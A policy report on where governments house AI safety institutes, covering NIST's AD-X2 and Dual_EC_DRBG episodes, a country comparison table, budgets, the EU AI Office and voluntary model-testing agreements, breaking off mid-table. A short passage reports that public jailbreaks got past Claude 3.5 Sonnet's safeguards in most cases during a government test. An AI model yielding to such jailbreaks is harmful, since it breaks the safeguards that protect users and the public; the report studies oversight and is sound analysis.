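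In 1952 the bureau's director, Allen Astin, tried to settle the matter with a test that Ritchie had helped design. According to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's own history, staff put AD-X2 into half of the batteries, chosen at random, and only Astin knew which ones. A panel that included Ritchie's people then inspected plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart. The bureau reported that the additive did nothing useful. Ritchie complained that the bureau had broken their agreement about when to add water during charging. Astin believed they had settled the point, but neither side had put it in writing.

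Ritchie had allies on the staff of the Senate's small-business committee, who asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to run its own tests. In December 1952 the committee announced that the tests had vindicated AD-X2, although MIT's report contained no conclusion about the product's commercial value. When the bureau tried to repeat eight of MIT's findings, it could confirm only that AD-X2 produced smaller bubbles in the weak acid of a nearly flat battery.

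The Post Office began returning Ritchie's mail, stamped "Fraudulent", on 24 February 1953. But Dwight Eisenhower had just become president, and his Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, wanted to help small businesses. Weeks had also chaired a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. At his request, the Postmaster General suspended the fraud order after three days. Weeks's assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, stopped the bureau from giving the public any information about battery additives and asked for Astin's resignation on 24 March. A week later, Weeks told senators that the bureau had ignored "the play of the market place".

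Weeks also argued, more persuasively, that the bureau was not supposed to approve or condemn products, yet its findings could shut down a small company through other agencies. Senator Homer Ferguson pressed the same point when Astin testified in June. Astin answered that other agencies did the regulating and that "we are a fact finding organization". He was right about the law, but the bureau's findings could still have the effect Ferguson described.

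By then, scientists had forced Weeks to retreat. As many as 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to leave, and losing those who worked on weapons would have delayed the guided missile programme. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, refused to organise the review of the AD-X2 tests that Weeks wanted unless Astin stayed in the meantime. Weeks agreed on 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect, and reinstated him in August. The Academy's committee later called the bureau's tests "excellent" and upheld its verdict on AD-X2, as Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) reported.

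Ritchie also won. The Post Office cancelled the fraud order the same week Astin got his job back. In 1956 the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its complaint after an examiner ruled that the testimony of satisfied customers counterbalanced the scientific evidence.

Science prevailed over politics up to a point, in that the bureau never changed its results. But as far as NIST's historians can tell, nobody ever lifted the ban on distributing its publications about battery additives. A review committee recommended that the Secretary share responsibility for policy on commercial product tests, and the bureau eventually gave up such testing. The AI institute's evaluations of named companies' models are more like that product testing than like calibrating thermometers.

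The law did not protect Astin either. The president could dismiss the director at will, and only custom had kept earlier directors in place when administrations changed. Martin argues that Astin's victory was political, since he never convinced the sceptical senators that his tests were right. They liked him personally, and Martin thinks a more outspoken director might have fared worse. So the affair is better evidence of how strongly scientists supported the bureau in 1953 than of any independence built into a measurement agency.

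### The suspect random-number generator

For years, few people outside cryptography noticed NIST's second major failure of independence. Computers need random numbers to make encryption keys, and they usually get them by using a formula to stretch a short random value into a long stream of bits. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST recommended four such formulas. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect American communications and also breaks into foreign ones.

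Dual_EC uses an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together and therefore multiplied by whole numbers. The standard fixes two public points on the curve, *P* and *Q*, and the generator keeps a secret number *s*. At each step it calculates the point *sQ* and outputs most of that point's horizontal coordinate. It also calculates *sP*, whose horizontal coordinate becomes the next secret number.

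If *P* and *Q* are truly random, nobody can feasibly work out the secret from the output. But the person who picked them might know a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. The output leaves out 16 bits of the coordinate, so that person can recover *sQ* by trying all 65,536 possibilities. Multiplying *sQ* by *d* gives *sP*, because *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*. This gives them the next secret number, so they can predict everything the generator produces afterwards. Cryptographers call a hidden key like *d* a trapdoor or backdoor.

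The NSA supplied the *P* and *Q* in the standard. NIST knew by 2005 that a trapdoor was possible. It added a method for generating other points, but products had to include the NSA's points to get NIST's validation. In 2006 researchers also found that the output was not quite random. Discarding more bits would have fixed this and made the trapdoor impractical, but the NSA said the fix was unnecessary and NIST agreed. Despite a public warning in 2007, NIST did not advise against using Dual_EC until September 2013, days after news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption. By the time of the review that followed, NIST had validated more than 50 encryption modules that contained the formula.

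NIST then asked its Visiting Committee to investigate, and the committee recruited seven outside experts. One of them, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor. He believed that NIST had acted in good faith but had "deferred extensively to NSA". At the time, NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves, and its staff were working on too many projects. The Defense Department was already using Dual_EC, which gave NIST another reason not to change it. Speaking to the experts, NIST's staff said they had asked whether a trapdoor existed, when they should have asked whether to standardise a formula that could have one.

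The law requires NIST to consult the NSA on security standards. Under a 1989 agreement, either agency could take a disagreement to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and NIST could not act until they had resolved it. Felten thought that if the agreement gave the NSA a veto, this would have been inappropriate and possibly unlawful. The corresponding clause in the 2010 version omits the procedure.

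The review was frank but limited. The NSA sent nobody to the experts' main meeting, and some documents were still under legal review when Felten wrote his assessment. The Visiting Committee concluded that NIST needed more cryptographers of its own and had to be able to reject the NSA's advice.

NIST (2015) reported that it had responded by removing Dual_EC from the draft of its revised standard and putting another $6 million into cryptography. It promised to publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. It was also setting up an appeals process and reviewing its agreement with the NSA. The money and the disclosure rule address the causes that Felten identified. The appeals process is weaker because it covers only whether NIST followed its own procedures, not whether a standard is sound. NIST still had to consult the NSA, since only Congress could remove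 that duty.

The experts also looked at a set of elliptic curves in NIST's standard for digital signatures. The NSA had supplied the starting numbers, or seeds, for those too, and NIST could not say how many seeds the NSA had tried before choosing these. If the NSA secretly knew that some curves were weak, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. Felten had no evidence that the NSA knew of any weakness, but he could not rule it out. NIST replied in 2015 that it was not aware of any attacks on the curves when people used them as its standards describe. Felten pointed out that NIST could have avoided the question by generating the seeds itself in a way the public could trust.

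Dual_EC is the more worrying precedent for an AI institute. Weeks attacked the bureau openly, so its supporters could see what they had to defend. With Dual_EC, NIST deferred in routine meetings to a partner that knew more than it did. An AI institute similarly depends on developers, who know their own models best, and on security agencies, including the NSA, which takes part in the government's AI testing.

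### Where the comparison with frontier AI is weak

Standards for buildings and encryption can take years to write because the things they govern change slowly. NIST's recommended elliptic curves were fifteen years old when it began to reconsider them. A frontier model may have a successor within months, so a law that cited a particular AI test could be out of date before it took effect. NIST's face recognition testing is the most useful precedent because it never stopped. *FRTE Demographics* lists a follow-up report from 2022 and a table of results that NIST updated in March 2025. A law can refer to a continuing programme like this without fixing the details of the test.

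The 2019 face-recognition study included 99 developers, so it would have lost only about one per cent of its participants if one had refused to take part. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, and a refusal by any of them would leave a large gap. Each company therefore has more bargaining power over NIST than Ritchie had.

The biggest difference between these cases and AI is access. Ritchie's powder was on sale to the public, and any cryptographer could read the formula for Dual_EC. NIST can subpoena evidence after a building collapse. But an unreleased AI model sits on its developer's computers, and NIST can't examine it without the developer's consent. NIST can examine a model freely if anyone can download its weights, but usually only after release. Face-recognition companies also took part by choice, but they gave NIST working software to run on photographs the companies had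 never seen. An AI developer can instead give NIST temporary remote access to a version the developer chooses.

The old cases fit AI testing fairly well in one respect. According to NIST's history, the bureau had put itself in the position of having to prove a negative, that AD-X2 had no benefit under any conditions. An evaluator who finds no dangerous ability in a model faces the same difficulty, because a better test might have found one.

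### What famous cases leave out

The famous cases are not a fair sample of NIST's work, because cases become famous when something goes visibly wrong or a standard succeeds. In 1952 testing for regulatory agencies took up only 0.05 per cent of the bureau's budget, and most of that work caused no trouble. Anyone who studied only encryption and the Cybersecurity Framework would also overestimate how often NIST's work has lasting force. Around the time of the 2014 review, NIST proposed to withdraw six federal standards, including one for generating passwords automatically.

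For judging independence, the more serious bias is in the opposite direction, because successful pressure tends to leave few traces. No one can count the cases in which a director dropped a test after a telephone call. The public learned about Astin's dismissal from a newspaper columnist, and the Dual_EC affair became a scandal only because of a leak.

NIST's history records one quieter defeat, over a waterproofing paint called Aquella. In the winter of 1945–46, two American magazines praised the paint and misreported the bureau's tests of it. Edward Condon, the director, wrote a letter correcting them, and more than 20,000 people who asked about the paint received copies. The letter annoyed people who hoped to sell Aquella, and the governor of Georgia took their complaint to Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace. Wallace withdrew the letter in June 1946, and the bureau sent out a summary of its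 test results instead. Nobody had disputed the measurements, and Condon kept his job.

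## Country comparison: where other governments put their institutes

Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, France, India and Australia all have national measurement institutes, but none made its measurement institute the sole host of its AI safety institute. The table shows where they put the work, with the United States and the European Union for comparison. The British and American figures are from 2026. Most of the others date from around each body's launch and may have changed since. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) gives the budgets for Canada, Singapore and the EU, and lists Japan's as unclear.

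| Country | Host | Host's main job | Legal basis | Powers over developers | Budget and staff, with date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Measurement and standards | Departmental decision under older statutes | None | $10m a year plus a loan; about 30 staff (2026) |
| United Kingdom | Cabinet Office; technology ministry until July 2026 | Supporting the prime minister and cabinet | Ministerial decision | None | £66m a year; over 100 technical staff (2026) |
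| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | IT skills and cybersecurity | Government decision | None | Budget unclear (2024) |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University | Research on trustworthy technology | Government designation | None | $37m to set up the centre (2022) |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Applied research | Government decision; AI Basic Act since January 2026 | None; a ministry enforces the Act | About 30 staff planned (2024) |
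| Canada | Industry ministry | Economic and science policy | Ministerial decision | None | C$50m over five years (2024) |
| France | Network led by the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | Security coordination; economic policy | Government decision, with no new legal body | None | Uses its members' staff (2025) |
| India | Electronics and IT ministry, with universities as partners | Technology policy | Part of a national AI programme | None | About $2.5m for the programme's safety strand (2024) |
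| Australia | Industry ministry | Economic and science policy | Ministerial decision | None | A$29.9m (2025) |
| European Union | European Commission | Proposing and enforcing EU law | Commission decision; AI Act | Can demand information, test, restrict and fine | €46.5m to set up (2024); over 125 staff (2025) |

### Britain's taskforce

Britain started with a small team close to the prime minister. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. The government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, promised the same "agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Hogarth would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

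The team worked inside the technology ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). By September it had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its first progress report (2023) described it as "a start-up inside government". But the ministry's top official still answered for its spending, and the usual Treasury controls applied.

DSIT had almost no expertise in frontier AI, so nobody could have justified choosing it by its scientific record, as American officials did with NIST. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had paused a doctorate to join. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce's researchers, hired from companies, universities and non-profits, had more than 50 years of experience between them. The taskforce had also signed up outside partners such as ARC Evals, a non-profit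 that had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

In November 2023 the taskforce became AISI, a directorate of the same ministry.

### Why not Britain's measurement laboratory

The ministry already owned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), founded in 1900, which maintains Britain's measurement standards. The national standards body, the British Standards Institution (BSI), was a private organisation with a royal charter. Since 2022, NPL and BSI had been working on a hub for AI standards with the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre for data science and AI. Ministers could probably have set up a voluntary testing team at NPL without a new law, as the United States did at NIST.

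Britain most likely did not put its institute in a standards agency because the prime minister was leading the project and had a deadline. Sunak wanted a research team in place by the AI Safety Summit at the start of November 2023, and he could assign some of his own staff to a unit in a ministry. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had previously run the prime minister's domestic private office in Downing Street.

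National security was another reason to put the institute near the centre of government. DSIT's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), argued that only governments could test for some dangers, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. The taskforce's advisory board included a deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency.

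The planned work also had little to do with formal standards. The paper gave the institute three core functions: testing advanced models, basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers. NPL's main work was physical measurement, which did not make it especially suited to any of these.

All this is inferred from the circumstances, as is the explanation for the White House's choice of NIST. Britain publicly discussed at least one other design. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, wanted a national laboratory called Sentinel. According to *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sentinel would have tested and researched safe AI and aimed to become the "brain" of both a British and an international regulator. Its advocates thought regulating AI would remain a research problem,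 so researchers and regulators would need to work unusually closely together.

The UK government kept part of the laboratory idea and dropped the regulator. DSIT wrote that AISI "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe and would have no responsibility for release decisions. NIST's institute has much the same limits, although no measurement agency was involved in the UK.

### The move to the Cabinet Office

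AISI changed hosts in July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AI strategy, AI in the public sector and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. Science and innovation went to the business ministry. The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister again, as the taskforce had been when it began.

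Dunlop, of the Institute for Government, a public administration think tank, called DSIT's break-up a mistake. *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* argued that DSIT could consider AI alongside other technologies, while the AI minister now had to work across two departments. Reorganisations also take up money and staff time. These objections concern AI policy as a whole, and it is less clear that they apply to a testing team that already had its own budget and leadership.

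AISI seems to have the prime minister's attention. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser until the end of September 2026, when she stepped back from both jobs and became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In November the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI companies using AI to build their next models (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to a panel of MPs the day after it was written and said he would publish it (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

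That influence is different from independence. A person who advises the prime minister while helping to run the institute can get its findings heard, but may also find it awkward to publish ones that embarrass the government. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business and trade committee, complained to AISI's director that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. In his letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), he added that the date AISI then proposed fell in a parliamentary recess. One badly handled request proves little about AISI's accountability, but a host close to the prime minister does not guarantee that MPs can question the institute easily.

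### Money and staff in London and Washington

Press reports give different ratios for the British and American institutes' budgets. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, a November 2026 Associated Press story carried by ABC News, put American funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, put the funding of AISI, the British institute, at almost six times that of its American counterpart.

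Most of the gap comes from how the two outlets counted American funding. The Associated Press counted only the $10 million that Congress appropriates each year. Transformer added a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal government technology. The institute can spend the loan over two years, so the total for 2026 comes to $15 million.

AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million into $161 million in October 2026. At that rate, about $1.34 to the pound, AISI has about $89 million a year. This is 5.9 times $15 million, which agrees with Transformer. It is also 8.9 times $10 million, so one-ninth would be closer than the Associated Press's one-eighth. The Associated Press may have used an older budget or a different exchange rate.

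Neither ratio seems to include the additional £120 million for AISI in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). They also leave out computing power, including AISI's priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion.

The staff figures are rougher. Gold's CNN report, *‘It feels like early COVID’*, put the American institute at roughly 30 people and the British one, AISI, at three times that. The true ratio must be higher, as Transformer also reported, because AISI counts more than 100 technical staff before adding its policy, operations and strategy teams. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen staff at the American institute in 2024, so it has grown since.

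Canada is a reason for caution about blaming NIST for the American institute's small budget. Its institute belongs to a ministry and got C$50 million over five years, about US$7 million a year, which is less than Congress gives the American one. In Britain, Sunak put an unusual amount of money into AI safety, and his successors continued the funding. Congress controls the American institute's budget wherever the institute sits. An agency with more political weight than NIST might have won more money from Congress, but no example exists to test this.

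### Hiring

AISI tells candidates that it accepts applicants of almost all nationalities for technical posts and sponsors their visas, although some posts require security vetting. Its other posts follow the civil service's nationality rules. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, also helped the institute. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says AISI approached the Commission in 2024 because it wanted to hire some of the most sought-after people in their fields.

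Most permanent jobs in the American civil service are open only to citizens. NIST can bring in foreign scientists as guest researchers, but that is less attractive than a permanent job to someone already working at an AI company. Hiring foreign scientists is one of the few areas where another American host might have made a practical difference. Contractors run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, and their employees are not civil servants, so the citizenship rule does not apply to them in the same way. Security clearance requirements would still have kept foreigners out of classified work.

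Both governments pay less than the companies do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credited AISI with attracting top technical people anyway. An AI policy expert told CNN that taking the job of director at the American institute required being "a missionary".

### Access to models and credit for findings

Britain had good access to unreleased models until September 2026. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords that June that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release. Another minister, Kanishka Narayan, said only Britain and the United States had such access, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Both ministers had an interest in praising the institute, but the developers' documents support them on the main point.

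Those documents are the system cards, or model cards, in which developers report how they tested a model. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed multiple vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American institute. This is good evidence that AISI did useful work on those models. It is weaker evidence about the American institute, because developers choose what goes into their cards and an agency can pass on findings privately. The White House had also restricted what the institute could publish in 2026, and three models are a small sample. The two institutes have also worked together. They ran a joint test in 2024, and NIST lists another joint exercise from the period when its institute was called CAISI.

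Then the American government interrupted Britain's access to new models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a September 2026 Politico report that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. AISI could do nothing about the interruption because it has no legal power to compel a company to share a model.

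Even a British law might not have solved this. It could ban companies from selling a model in Britain before AISI had tested it, but it could hardly force an American company to hand over an unreleased model against the US government's wishes. The countries that host the leading developers have a kind of access that other countries get only with the host country's consent.

MPs have nevertheless called for legal powers. On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no statutory access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a release. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe.

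The government had shown little interest in such powers a year earlier. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, the minister replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). By 2026 Narayan was willing to consider regulation to force testing before deployment, if needed. The British institute has therefore spent three years in two ministries with no more enforcement power than the American one, which suggests that the measurement mandate is not what kept the American institute weak.

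### Japan's IT agency

Japan set up its institute in February 2024 at the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the economy ministry. IPA runs national examinations for IT specialists and trains people to protect infrastructure from cyberattacks. It also runs Japan's scheme for certifying the security of IT products and its programme for validating encryption modules, a counterpart to the one NIST runs with Canada.

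Although IPA is not a measurement agency, it does some of the same work as NIST's computing laboratory. Japan's measurement institute is part of a different body, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. A government looking for experience in testing software had good reason to prefer IPA.

A council of about ten ministries and agencies oversees the institute's direction. It includes the foreign, defence and economy ministries, the digital agency and the police. Several research institutes also take part, including the one with the measurement laboratory. Araujo and colleagues describe the institute as established under the cabinet-level Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, which reflects this shared control. No ministry has to hand AI over to another, and the institute can draw on all of them. Decisions are probably slower, since more ministries have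 to agree.

The early publications of Japan's institute resemble NIST's. In 2024 the institute issued guides to evaluating AI safety and to red-teaming, and worked with NIST on a document matching Japan's guidelines for business to NIST's risk framework. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes research and use and contains no fines, so the institute had no enforcement regime to support.

### Research hosts in South Korea and Singapore

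South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory that works on telecommunications and computing. The Korea Research Institute of Standards and Science, the country's measurement agency, was an obvious alternative, but ETRI already employed AI researchers.

Korea is useful for this comparison because it later passed a law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to manage the risks, and it lets the science ministry investigate companies and order them to correct violations. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a trivial sum for a frontier developer, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

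The Act also provides for Korea's safety institute, but officials enforce the Act while the institute's researchers do the measuring. American states divide the work on petrol pumps in much the same way.

In May 2024, Singapore designated an existing university centre as its AI safety institute. It had funded the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 to research technologies that help people trust digital systems. Araujo and colleagues thought there was too little information to tell whether the centre had really become an AI safety institute. A university host has academic freedom and ready access to researchers, but it is far removed from the officials who might act on a dangerous result. Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, helped fund the centre and remained responsible for policy.

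### France's network and the other ministries

France comes closest to the American choice. In January 2025 it announced a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI (INESIA), which brings together four existing bodies without creating a new legal entity: the cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, a team of government experts on digital regulation, and the national metrology and testing laboratory (LNE). The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security leads the network with a directorate of the economy ministry.

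LNE had tested AI systems for years and had offered companies a certificate for their AI development processes since 2021. In that respect it goes further than NIST, but it is only one of the institute's four members and does not lead it. French ministers evidently valued LNE's methods but wanted the security side of government in charge.

In Canada, too, the measurement experts are involved in the institute but do not run it. The industry ministry set up the institute in November 2024, and part of the research takes place at the National Research Council, which houses the country's measurement laboratory. Australia announced its institute a year later and placed it in the industry department, which already contained the National Measurement Institute. India announced its institute in January 2025 under the electronics and IT ministry, and universities and other research bodies do the technical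 work.

Most of these laboratories concentrate on physical quantities such as mass, time and voltage, and few had anything like NIST's record in computer security or its mandate for AI, which is why many governments passed over them.

### The EU AI Office: tester and enforcer

The European Union put testing and enforcement in one place, the AI Office, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, established within its own ranks in early 2024. The office does much of what a safety institute does, and has an AI safety unit and a seat in the international network. It also supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for those models.

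Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

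Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can start by asking a developer for documents. If those are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the model's API or by other means, including the source code. Depending on what it finds, it can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine developers, including for refusing access for a test, up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

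The AI Office can require a test, while AISI and NIST have to ask for one. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold, but does not need its approval to release the model. Developers that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The enforcement powers were four months old at the start of December 2026, too new to show whether combining the jobs works. A possible drawback is that a developer may tell a friendly tester about a weakness that it would hide from an official who can fine it. Narayan did not list the EU, despite its legal powers, among those who had access before release, which may reflect this. But the EU's late start and the shortage of leading developers in Europe could explain its absence equally well.

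The European model does not make the tester politically independent either. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, whose political leaders also want a strong European AI industry. A company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, but the court offers less protection against a decision not to investigate.

### How researchers classify the institutes

Araujo and colleagues sorted the bodies by what they do. They used "first wave" for the British, American and Japanese institutes, which were technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The EU AI Office dated from the same period, but they treated it as distinct because it regulates. They considered the Singaporean and Canadian bodies potentially similar to the first wave. France was then planning an AI evaluation centre, which they thought might be the start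 of a second wave more interested in innovation. They left out a Chinese network of research organisations because the government seemed to be little involved in it.

The first wave of institutes in the October 2024 study includes one housed in a ministry, one in a measurement agency and one in an IT agency. If the host determined what an institute was like, these three should not have ended up in the same group. That counts against a strong host effect, although the institutes were at most a year old at the time and had all grown out of the same British summit.

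There are hints in the same study that a host may affect an institute's secondary work more than its powers. The study listed evaluations as an activity of all three institutes. It also listed developing standards for the American and Japanese institutes, which were in agencies with experience of technical standards, but for the British one, which was in a ministry, it listed research and international coordination instead. This difference has since shrunk. In October 2026 the Treasury included developing technical standards in AISI's work, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help set the requirements for private testing firms, which Britain's accreditation service could then certify.

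The study also reported that some analysts thought the institutes duplicated existing standards bodies, a criticism that has little force against an institute inside NIST. Others worried that closeness to industry might affect the institutes' impartiality. That concern applies to any institute that depends on companies for access, wherever it is housed.

Araujo and colleagues took most of the entries in their overview from an earlier survey by Alex Petropoulos for the International Center for Future Generations, a European think tank, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Neither study was designed to measure how a host agency affects an institute.

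### The network's new name

The institutes' international network has moved towards NIST's vocabulary. Its founding mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) dates from a meeting in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The statement described the members' institutes and offices as "technical organisations" that aim to advance AI safety. Some members, such as Australia at the time, had no dedicated institute and were represented by a government office.

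In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety". The UK government attributed the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development in its official notice, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members had agreed on the name in San Diego, and Britain became the network's coordinator. The ten members stayed the same, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025).

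The network later met in Seoul and produced a document on best practice in evaluation. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduced the document, which is recognisably the work of a measurement community.

Politics probably contributed to the change, since the American and British institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier in 2025. Still, the new name fits what the members do. Most of them are housed outside measurement agencies, but all of them spend much of their effort on measuring. So although the American institute is in NIST, it is not unusual in measuring rather than regulating.

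### What ten dissimilar cases can show

Only one of the ten cases, the American institute at NIST, is clearly housed in a measurement agency, so a statistical comparison is not possible. Anything unusual about the American institute could come from NIST, or from Congress, the presidency, civil service rules or the presence of most of the leading developers in the United States. France and Canada add little to the comparison because their measurement laboratories do only part of the work.

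The cases are also not independent. Several governments copied the British example, some with British help, so similar powers may simply reflect the common model.

Though few, these cases are enough to rule out two strong claims. The table lists four institutes without enforcement power in British, Canadian, Indian and Australian ministries, so measurement agencies are not the only bodies that produce them. Korea passed a law that provides for enforcement and left its testers in a research laboratory, so enforcement does not require moving testers out of a technical agency. Both comparisons suggest that legislation decides whether anyone can compel a developer.

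The EU case is harder to interpret because the choice of host followed from the law. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and when lawmakers later added rules for general-purpose models, they needed an enforcer. They chose the Commission, which already enforced EU law in other fields. The legislators' decision to regulate explains both the AI Office's strong powers and its place in the Commission. Moving the American institute to a regulatory agency would not by itself give it similar powers.

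Changes within one country make for a better comparison, since much else stays the same. Britain's July 2026 move is the only clear change of host in the group. AISI gained no statutory powers from it, and the MPs' report in November described the same dependence on voluntary access. But the move came with a new prime minister, and the new money followed three months later, so it will be hard to tell how much of any later change is due to the Cabinet Office.

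## The testing record: what voluntary access achieved without enforcement powers

The US institute cannot demand access to an unreleased model, so since 2024 it has tested only those that developers chose to share. In June 2026, by contrast, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power held outside NIST, and two of Anthropic's models went offline within hours.

### What the companies agreed to

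Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute in August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which states what two parties intend to do and is usually not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release. It would research risks and remedies with the companies and, working closely with its British counterpart, suggest safety improvements.

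On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in a notice that soon disappeared from its website. The 2024 agreements continued under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Testing had become more thorough by then. NIST said that developers frequently supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because evaluators cannot easily tell whether a model that refuses to write attack code is able to write it. NIST also said that evaluators from other agencies could take part and that the agreements allowed for classified tests.

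The companies get something in return. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* argued that combining government expertise with the company's own experience would help it manage national security and public safety risks.

The institute can test a model, discuss it with other agencies and tell the developer what it found, but it cannot delay the model's release. Neither announcement mentions a penalty for a company that declines a test, sends a weaker version or ends the agreement, and no federal statute provides one. Until June 2026, a company that refused would probably have lost little more than goodwill in Washington.

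### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The British and American test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. In one set of tasks, the American team asked the model to improve other machine-learning models. A score of 0 per cent meant no improvement, and 100 per cent meant the most that humans had achieved. The upgraded Claude averaged 57 per cent, against 48 per cent for the best comparison model.

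The Americans also tried publicly available jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse, and the safeguards failed in most cases. Anthropic had already released the model in October, a month before the institutes published their report. Other models had the same weakness, so the finding gave little reason to single out this one. Even a regulator would have needed a rule about how weak safeguards may be, and none existed.

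The two institutes were still working together in 2026, when AISI reported their joint finding that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed leading American models in cyber capabilities.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

Some of CAISI's most detailed published work needed no agreement with a developer. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, is a Chinese open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. CAISI ran it on cloud processors in April 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives the results on nine benchmarks, some of which appear below.

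| Benchmark | Type of task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
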